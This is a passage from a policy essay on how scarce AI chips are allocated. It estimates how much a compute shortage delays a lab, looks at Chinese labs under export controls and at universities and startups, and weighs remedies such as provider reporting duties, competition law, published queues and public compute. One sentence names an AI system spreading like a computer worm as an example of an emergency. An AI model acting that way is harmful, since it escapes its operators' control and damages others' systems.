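| 25 times (Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026) | 22 months | 35 months |

By this calculation, even a 25-fold disadvantage in hardware causes a delay of less than two years, which would be serious for a company but short for a country.

A laboratory with a quarter of its rival's chips stays nine months behind even as it improves its algorithms, because the rival improves its own too. If the rival also doubles its chips every year and the smaller laboratory can't get any more, the fourfold gap becomes eightfold after one year and sixteenfold after two, and the delay grows from nine months to fourteen and then nineteen.

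Discovering better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers test ideas by training models. A laboratory with fewer chips can therefore test fewer ideas. If having a quarter of a rival's chips limited a laboratory's efficiency growth to 2.5-fold a year, it would need a year and a half to reach the rival's present level (ln 4 ÷ ln 2.5). Nobody knows the actual rate, and a laboratory that is behind can copy published methods, which costs much less than inventing them.

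Some ideas also work better for those who already have a lot of compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example involving mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. It might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Two laboratories could then get very different benefits from the same paper. Multiplying both laboratories' compute by the same efficiency figure hides this difference and makes the smaller one look better off than it is.

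### Training a leading model

A laboratory needs chips to train its next model, do research and serve its users, and a shortage affects each differently. The calculation doesn't account for these differences because it treats all compute as having a single use.

Training a leading model takes fewer chips than many people think. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. He says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and that public estimates have usually been too high.

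An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it gets 40% of that in practice, which is an assumption, a run of 10^26 operations takes these times:

- **757 H100s**, the most a data center can rent to a Chinese company without an American license: more than ten years
- **1,000 H100s**, the small developer's cluster: eight years
- **Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents:** about 36 days
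- **Colossus 2:** less than three days

A site with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity could, in theory, train a model of this size in about five weeks, but Huawei's chips may lose more time to slow connections and failures. A Chinese laboratory also doesn't have Anthropic's unpublished algorithms. If its own were a year behind, it would need six times as many operations and about seven months, which would still be feasible if one laboratory got the whole site.

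The threshold of 757 chips is a much bigger obstacle than the difference between the two data centers. A refusal shuts laboratories out of training leading models only if they are left with hundreds or a few thousand chips, rather than tens of thousands.

### Research and serving users

A final training run is quick, but the leading laboratories still want many chips, largely for research. Kaplan thinks compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. The experiments that produce better algorithms need chips too.

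*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a laboratory might disclose its compute use, with 64% going to research and development on more capable models and 19% to serving customers. If that laboratory lost half its chips but kept serving every customer, the compute left for research and other work would fall from 81% of the original total to 31%, a cut of more than 60%.

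Larsen and Dean, who want companies to slow down deliberately, estimate that holding research compute to 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They call this a rough estimate. It also applies to companies that would keep their best researchers and existing models, which a startup without chips doesn't have.

Unlike training, serving users takes more chips as the number of users grows, though a laboratory can use older chips or chips spread across several sites. A laboratory with too few chips can still have an excellent model, but it has to turn people away, limit how much each person can ask, or offer a smaller model. Because revenue from users pays for the next model, a shortage may also slow research a year later.

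A supplier's refusal does the most lasting damage when it takes away research compute. Outsiders are also least likely to notice this loss, because they can't see which experiments a laboratory didn't run.

### What has happened to Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies have stayed surprisingly close to the leading American ones. Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months before the November restrictions and expects it to grow to nine. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, a lead of three to six months is an advantage of only 1.6 to 2.4 times, far smaller than the 25-fold difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's output.

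The Chinese laboratories' success is better evidence that the restrictions had gaps than that good chips are unnecessary, because the laboratories weren't working with Huawei's chips alone. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted by China Money Network, says Chinese companies "are still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models." A White House adviser said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot AI, one of the strongest Chinese developers, had used such chips in Thailand. Distillation also contributed to the laboratories' success.

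The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its rented Nvidia chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The article relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot could be wrong about how well it would adapt. Each release might also be a smaller improvement, which the time between releases doesn't measure.

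If each release were still as large a step as before, Moonshot would make half as much progress a year. It would fall further behind every year, whereas the simple calculation of effective compute gives a fixed delay. A company that improves half as fast as its rivals may lose its customers and researchers long before it runs out of chips.

The next year should provide a much better test, because Chinese laboratories now have fewer ways around the restrictions. One useful measure would be pretraining loss, which Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish and which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If chips matter as much as Moonshot fears, a laboratory's loss should improve more slowly after it loses its chips. However, pretraining loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems, so a laboratory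 could cut back on that stage without affecting its loss.

### Universities and startups

Universities have been short of compute for years. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they had, then measured how long it would take to train existing models on it. One of these models, Pythia-1B, had originally been trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, with better settings, four GPUs could do the same training in 18 days.

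That result is encouraging for a university that wants to study how models learn. But Pythia-1B is a small model, and a training run of 10^26 operations is more than 50,000 times larger than the one that produced it. A university with four GPUs can do useful science on small models but has no prospect of training a leading one. The study also covers only what is feasible, so it doesn't measure how many projects researchers gave up or how many researchers left for companies with more chips.

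The evidence on startups is thinner. A convincing study would compare startups that got the chips they asked for with similar ones that didn't, and follow both for a few years. Researchers would need the lists of unfilled orders, which suppliers keep private.

Rental prices give a rough idea of the effect on those that can still rent. The price of a B300 rose from $4.55 to $7.19 an hour between November 2025 and November 2026, so a startup with a fixed budget could buy 37% less time on one. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they would make up for that loss in about three months, provided the startup can wait.

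## Proposals to make private allocation answerable to the public

When Microsoft gives Copilot the chips a startup wanted to rent, or Nvidia fills another neocloud's order first, the customer who loses usually has no right to an explanation. Governments could change this by imposing public duties on compute providers, applying competition law, requiring suppliers to treat customers alike, or buying chips and allocating them themselves. They could also decide that contracts are sufficient.

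### Public duties for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI partly through the companies that supply its computing. Banks already work this way, since the law makes them identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious transfers. A compute provider would act as a securer, protecting models from theft; a record keeper, tracking who used how much compute; a verifier, checking customers' identities and claims; and an enforcer, limiting or cutting off customers who break the rules.

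The case for this is that regulators depend heavily on what AI developers report about themselves, whereas cloud companies have separate evidence, much of which they already collect for billing. Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to customers running very large jobs, which cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so a student renting eight chips wouldn't be affected.

Suppose a developer rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days to train a model. (The numbers are invented.) The provider could follow the work in five steps:

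1. Before signing, it runs a know-your-customer check, which establishes who the developer is, who owns it, and whether it is on a government blacklist.
2. The reservation shows how many chips the developer wants, for how long, and that it needs them linked together.
3. During the run, the provider sees how busy its hardware is. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while the load from serving users rises and falls with the time of day. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell the two apart without reading the customer's data.
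4. The provider then estimates the total. At 990 trillion operations a second, 30,000 chips could do at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If they averaged 40% of that speed, they did about 1.0 × 10^26.
5. It compares the estimate with what the developer declared, and reports any large mismatch.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. This run would be just over that threshold. But if the provider only guessed that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of full speed, its estimate would range from 0.8 to 1.3 × 10^26, too wide to tell whether the developer had to report. The provider would need to measure the chips' actual speed.

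Customer privacy keeps providers from verifying more important facts, such as what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Confirming these currently requires direct access to the customer's code and data. "Confidential computing" would let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but it needs more research. A developer could also split the run between two clouds, each of which would perform only about 5 × 10^25 operations, so Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form that lets a regulator add up the figures. The proposal also covers companies that train models in their own data centers, as Google does, but a company checking itself is a much weaker safeguard.

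Operation counts have also become a poorer guide to capability since 2024. A reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A lower threshold would cover them, but also many more customers who pose no unusual danger.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But the American rule on remote access revives part of the idea for one group of customers, because a data center operator can't tell whether it needs a license unless it knows which tenants have Chinese parent companies and how much computing power they rent.

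The main objection to the proposal is that it gives legal authority to companies that already have too much say over who gets compute. Microsoft, for example, could inspect a rival's training run in the name of safety. Large penalties for missed violations would also encourage over-compliance, as the American rule on remote access reportedly did. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could write AI safety rules into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. This is the hardest part of the proposal to defend, because it would extend the companies' discretion without putting anyone in charge of checking it.

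The best reply is to separate the roles, since keeping records gives a provider no new choice about whom to serve. The provider could report what it finds, a public body could decide whether to restrict the customer, and the customer could challenge the decision. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI already provides part of this separation, because it doesn't allow suspension just because an official requests it. A law could give a five-person startup the same protection. In an emergency, such as an AI system spreading like a computer worm, a provider would still have to act before the public body decides and justify its action afterward.

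If the scheme worked, providers would tell regulators about large training runs that developers had failed to report or had described wrongly, with few false alarms. Regulators should also check whether providers drop many more customers just above the size limit than just below it. If so, the duty would be shutting out lawful developers.

### What competition law can do

Competition law is already enforced through investigators, courts and fines, so authorities could use it against a supplier without a new AI law. It applies to chip designers as well as cloud companies. Three of its ideas are especially relevant to compute.

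Even a dominant company can usually refuse to supply a customer. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court left only a narrow exception, mainly for a company that gives up a profitable arrangement with a rival in order to hurt it. Under the European Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment (1998), a rival refused supply must normally show that it can't do without the product, that the refusal would eliminate it as a competitor, and that the supplier has no objective justification. A startup that could rent AMD chips would struggle to show the first, and a supplier with nothing left to sell would have a strong justification for refusing.

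Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another, as Nvidia would be doing if it sold its chips only to buyers who also took its networking equipment. Self-preference means using a strong position in one market to favor your own business in a neighboring one. Microsoft's policy of supplying Copilot before Azure's customers resembles self-preference, but a regulator would have to show that Microsoft was harming competition and not just using its own property. This would be hard to show while Microsoft keeps renting chips to its competitors.

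A condition on resale doesn't fit neatly into any of these. A good test case is Nvidia's July 2026 program, under which it reportedly wanted some cloud companies to rent only to approved customers. American courts would weigh the harm to competition against Nvidia's business reasons, and Nvidia could argue that it had guaranteed the rent. European law is generally stricter about suppliers that limit whom a buyer may sell to. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pulls Back on AI Cloud Financing Plan as Antitrust Questions Mount* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia could also have received 50% of these companies' revenue above a set level. Taking a share of revenue isn't illegal in itself, but a supplier that takes half of a cloud company's extra revenue and also chooses its customers starts to look like a partner in the business.

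Merger review is mainly designed for companies that buy other companies outright, so it is less suited to suppliers that invest in their customers. The OECD survey of AI infrastructure warns that firms may gain market power through partnerships and deals to hire a rival's staff, both of which can be too small or too unusual to require notification. A supplier could also favor developers it part-owns when allocating scarce chips. Competing developers couldn't check for this, but an authority with access to order records could.

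#### Where the cases stood in December 2026

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia for years, without a public result. The investigation began under President Biden, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). It covers Nvidia's sales methods, investments and other deals, and whether the company pressured its customers. Officials are also asking whether buying Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open AI models, would let Nvidia control how models reach users. They are reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq to avoid a merger review. In that deal, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company.

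The European Union has gone furthest in regulating cloud companies. On December 8, 2026, it made Amazon and Microsoft the first "gatekeepers" for cloud computing under its Digital Markets Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The act normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers in the EU. The Commission had not designated any cloud services before because they sell mostly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. It therefore opened special investigations in November 2025 and told both companies in June 2026 that it thought they qualified, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

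Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that Amazon and Microsoft must let customers move their data out continuously and switch between software services on their clouds. The companies have six months to comply, and the maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual revenue. For Microsoft that would be over $21 billion, since its cloud business alone took in $214 billion in its last financial year. Few of the Digital Markets Act's other articles suit cloud computing, and the European Commission is still investigating whether the law can deal with the industry's problems.

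These duties would help a developer leave Amazon's cloud but would do little for one that asked Amazon for 1,000 chips and got none. The act's list of covered services also leaves out chips, so the act does not apply to Nvidia. In July, the French competition authority described its own investigation of Nvidia as almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). France also hosted a summit of the G7's competition authorities on key inputs into AI in early December (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*).

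Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has moved more slowly on cloud services. After a long study, it concluded that competition in the market wasn't working well, and AWS and Microsoft were to face further investigations, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft "strategic market status", which allows the authority to set special rules for a company, but it covers Microsoft's business software, not its cloud. A final decision is due by February 13, 2027. In October, the authority said both companies could do more to make it easier to switch cloud providers, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). It was still collecting evidence on the subject in early December, according to the timetable in EconoTimes'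 *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

The Chinese case is the only one that directly concerns a duty to supply. When China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms and not to tie the two companies' products together. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken these conditions and China's antimonopoly law, and said it would investigate further. American export controls prohibit some of the sales that the Chinese conditions seem to require, so Nvidia may be unable to obey both governments. China can also use the case as a bargaining chip, so it is poor evidence of how competition law would apply in a less political dispute.

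#### Too slow for a startup?

These cases move slowly compared with the chip industry. The deadline for Amazon and Microsoft to comply falls about a year and a half after the EU opened its cloud investigations, and Nvidia releases new chips every year. A startup with two months of cash can't wait for any of these authorities. The OECD describes competition enforcement in AI infrastructure as limited so far. Suppliers can also point to a shortage as a lawful reason for almost any single refusal.

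Defenders of competition law can reply that it changes what companies do long before anyone wins a case. Nvidia reportedly paused parts of its July program amid antitrust worries, before any regulator had acted. This is decent evidence of deterrence, but fear of competition law can stop good arrangements as well as bad ones, and the pause probably hurt the smallest cloud companies most.

The EU's decision covers Amazon and Microsoft but not Google, which allows an unusually good test of the law. From June 2027, researchers can compare how long customers take to move a large model and its data out of each company's cloud, and how much it costs them. If moving becomes faster and cheaper for Amazon's and Microsoft's customers but not for Google's, the law is working. An authority could use Nvidia's order records to check whether cloud companies that also buy AMD's chips wait longer for Nvidia's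 than similar companies that don't.

### Equal treatment, or at least a published queue

The AI Now Institute wants the law to bar compute providers from discriminating among customers. Telephone and electricity companies have had such duties for decades, and some of the rules they follow cover shortages.

Order No. 888, issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in 1996, requires American utilities that own power lines to carry other companies' electricity on terms comparable to those they give themselves. When a line is overloaded, the owner can't cut off other companies first to keep the capacity for itself. A companion order made utilities post their available capacity online. Equivalent rules for cloud providers would stop Microsoft from filling Copilot's needs before it offered anything to Azure's customers, and would let those customers see how much capacity was left.

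Under an American program called Telecommunications Service Priority, telephone companies must install and repair lines for emergency services, hospitals and other essential users before anyone else's. The program doesn't treat all these users equally, but the government has published its categories. Compute has no such list, so a hospital that runs its diagnoses on rented chips has only the priority it negotiated.

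The closest parallel to chip allocation is the line of power plants waiting to connect to the US grid. Utilities used to study applications mostly in the order they arrived, so developers filed speculative applications to hold a place, much as chip buyers place duplicate orders. By the end of 2023, the lines held about 2,600 gigawatts of proposed projects, roughly twice the capacity of all existing US power plants. Most projects that join the lines never get built. In July 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order No. 2023 replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". Applicants must now pay larger deposits and show that they control a site, and they often pay a penalty if they withdraw.

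That is very close to the rule Jensen Huang says Nvidia follows. So a readiness test can be fair, and FERC, a public authority facing a similar problem, chose one too. The difference is that FERC published its rule, applied it to every applicant, and hears complaints from those who think a utility broke it.

An outside auditor could check Nvidia's queue without publishing any customer's name or price. Here are three invented orders for the same product:

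| Order | Placed | Building ready | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 1 | June 1 | September 1 |
| B | April 1 | May 1 | May 15 |
| C | May 1 | June 1 | August 1 |

B ordered later than A but got its chips first, which follows the rule because A's building wasn't ready in May. C also got its chips before A, but A's and C's buildings were both ready on June 1 and A had ordered two months earlier, so Nvidia would have to explain that delivery. It might have a good explanation, such as a missing cable at A's site. An auditor who found only 5 unexplained queue jumps in 1,000 orders could reassure everyone in the queue, but 200 would show that Nvidia was also following a second, unpublished rule.

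The comparison with electricity fails in several ways, though. A grid operator doesn't need to care how customers use the power, while a cloud company has good reason to turn away a customer who wants chips for mass surveillance. A strict duty to serve everyone would conflict with proposals to make providers enforce safety rules. An AI chip also loses much of its value while its buyer waits, whereas electricity is the same product next year. And power lines are usually local monopolies whose owners earn a regulated return, so regulators control the price as well as the queue.

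Price matters most in these proposals. If the law stopped Nvidia from choosing among customers but left it free to set prices, Nvidia could raise them until demand no longer exceeded supply. Every buyer would face the same terms, and the richest would get the chips. A university might well prefer a seller that discriminates in its favor. But if regulators also capped prices, chip companies would have less reason to build the capacity that would end the shortage.

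Publishing allocations could also make collusion easier. The OECD survey warns that collusion may become more likely as parts of the AI supply chain mature, especially where a few firms dominate. If all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had to publish their allocations in detail, each could see whether the others were holding back supply, which they would need to know to run a cartel.

These problems count much more against a duty of equal treatment than against a duty of disclosure. A supplier could publish its allocation rule and keep individual orders confidential, while an auditor reported only how often the supplier broke the rule. The supplier could still favor small cloud companies if it disclosed that it did. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) covers Huang's dealings with Megaspeed. A duty of disclosure would answer some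 of the questions about those dealings, because inspecting the queue would show whether Megaspeed had jumped it.

A disclosure rule would be working if unexplained queue jumps became rarer from one audit to the next, and if small buyers with finished buildings waited no longer than large buyers that ordered on the same day. Regulators would also have to watch total orders. If buyers responded to the rule by placing more speculative orders to hold a place, publication would make the queue worse, as it did on the grid.

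### Public compute

Governments can also buy chips themselves and lend them to people whom the market serves badly. Competition authorities appear to support public compute as a way around the very high cost of entry, based on the OECD survey. The two best-known programs are the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States and EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers.

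Public projects are small compared with a private cluster such as SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s, based on Epoch AI's comparison of it with Huawei's site in Horinger. The table compares public projects with Colossus 2.

| Public project | Size | H100 equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany, opened 2025 | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | about 24,000 | 2% |
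| NAIRR, as a federal task force proposed it in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | about 31,000 | 3% |
| Solstice, a US Energy Department system announced in 2025 | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | about 227,000 | 20% |
| Each "AI gigafactory" in the EU's 2025 plan | about 100,000 advanced chips | 100,000 to 250,000 | 9% to 22% |

The NAIRR row is calculated as if the government spent the entire $2.6 billion on renting GB300s at $4.00 an hour. That would get it about 12,400 chips for six years, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. This estimate is high, because the money also had to cover data, software and staff. The pilot program that began in January 2024 was far smaller than the proposal and relied partly on gifts, including $20 million of Azure credits from Microsoft and $30 million of support from Nvidia. The last two rows show what governments planned, not what researchers can use.

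Still, existing public machines can train large models. JUPITER could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months if it did nothing else and its chips averaged 40% of full speed. In 2022 the BigScience workshop, an international group of researchers, used 384 chips on a public French supercomputer for about three and a half months to train BLOOM, an openly licensed language model with 176 billion parameters.

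Access to public supercomputers depends on who funded them. On EuroHPC machines, the EU allots a share of the time in proportion to its contribution, up to half, and the host country and its partners allot the rest. Expert reviewers judge most large requests, and startups can apply for free time on machines set aside for AI. In the American pilot, researchers and teachers apply to the National Science Foundation and its partners. Solstice differs because the Energy Department is building it with two private suppliers, Oracle and Nvidia.

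Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that the users of such resources should have a say in the rules. He draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without selling them or handing them to the state. The systems that lasted tended to have clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Most people affected by the rules could also help change them. By that standard, a program in which an agency writes the rules and researchers only apply is still mostly government allocation. A committee that included elected users and offered rejected applicants a fast appeal would come closer to what Ostrom described.

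Critics can argue that public compute only adds another gatekeeper, with slower procurement and more politics. The government usually has to buy its chips from Nvidia, so it joins the same queue as other buyers, and in a shortage it may take chips that a startup would otherwise have bought. A grant committee may also favor famous universities, just as lenders favor famous tenants.

These objections are partly right, but a second gatekeeper is useful if it chooses differently from the first. Cloud companies all tend to turn away customers who can't pay or can't commit for a year. A committee that judges scientific merit will turn away different people, so fewer good projects will be rejected everywhere. Public compute doesn't need to match Colossus 2 to do this. It probably can't let many outsiders build a leading model, but it can support researchers who study models independently of the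 companies that sell them.

Public programs are also much easier to evaluate than private suppliers, because reviewers give each application a score. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it, following both groups for three years. If the winners published more useful work, built models that other people used, or stayed in public research more often, the program made a difference. If the two groups did equally well, those who missed out must have found compute elsewhere or not needed it.

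### The case for leaving allocation to contracts

A government could reasonably adopt none of these proposals. Suppliers and customers have adjusted to the shortage faster than any regulator. Nvidia helped pay for its suppliers' new plants, TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and some neoclouds began offering shorter rentals. Nvidia's guarantees helped cloud companies with small tenants get loans. No authority ordered any of this, and a rule limiting suppliers' choice of partners might have prevented some of it.

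Public rules also favor some companies over others. The American licensing rule for chips going to Southeast Asia, for example, favors American cloud companies over local ones. Regulated access can also be slow. New power plants wait years to connect to the regulated American grid, longer than almost anyone waits for a GPU.

However, contracts protect people in proportion to their bargaining power. OpenAI could negotiate its suspension clauses, while an ordinary customer has to accept the standard ones. A contract also does nothing for people who never signed it, such as a patient whose hospital loses its AI service or a researcher who can't test a model because its owner controls the only chips it runs on. A modest law could address some of these problems without changing the order in which customers get compute. For example, it could guarantee every customer notice of a suspension, the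 reasons for it and time to copy its data, except in urgent cases.

The case for contracts depends largely on whether the shortage is temporary. As new data centers open in 2027 and 2028, small developers should find it easier to rent a few hundred chips for a few months without paying for everything in advance. If they do, scarcity mostly caused the hard terms of 2026, and new rules about who gets chips first would have come too late to help anyone. If chips become plentiful and small developers still can't rent this way, it will be much harder to blame the shortage for suppliers' choices.
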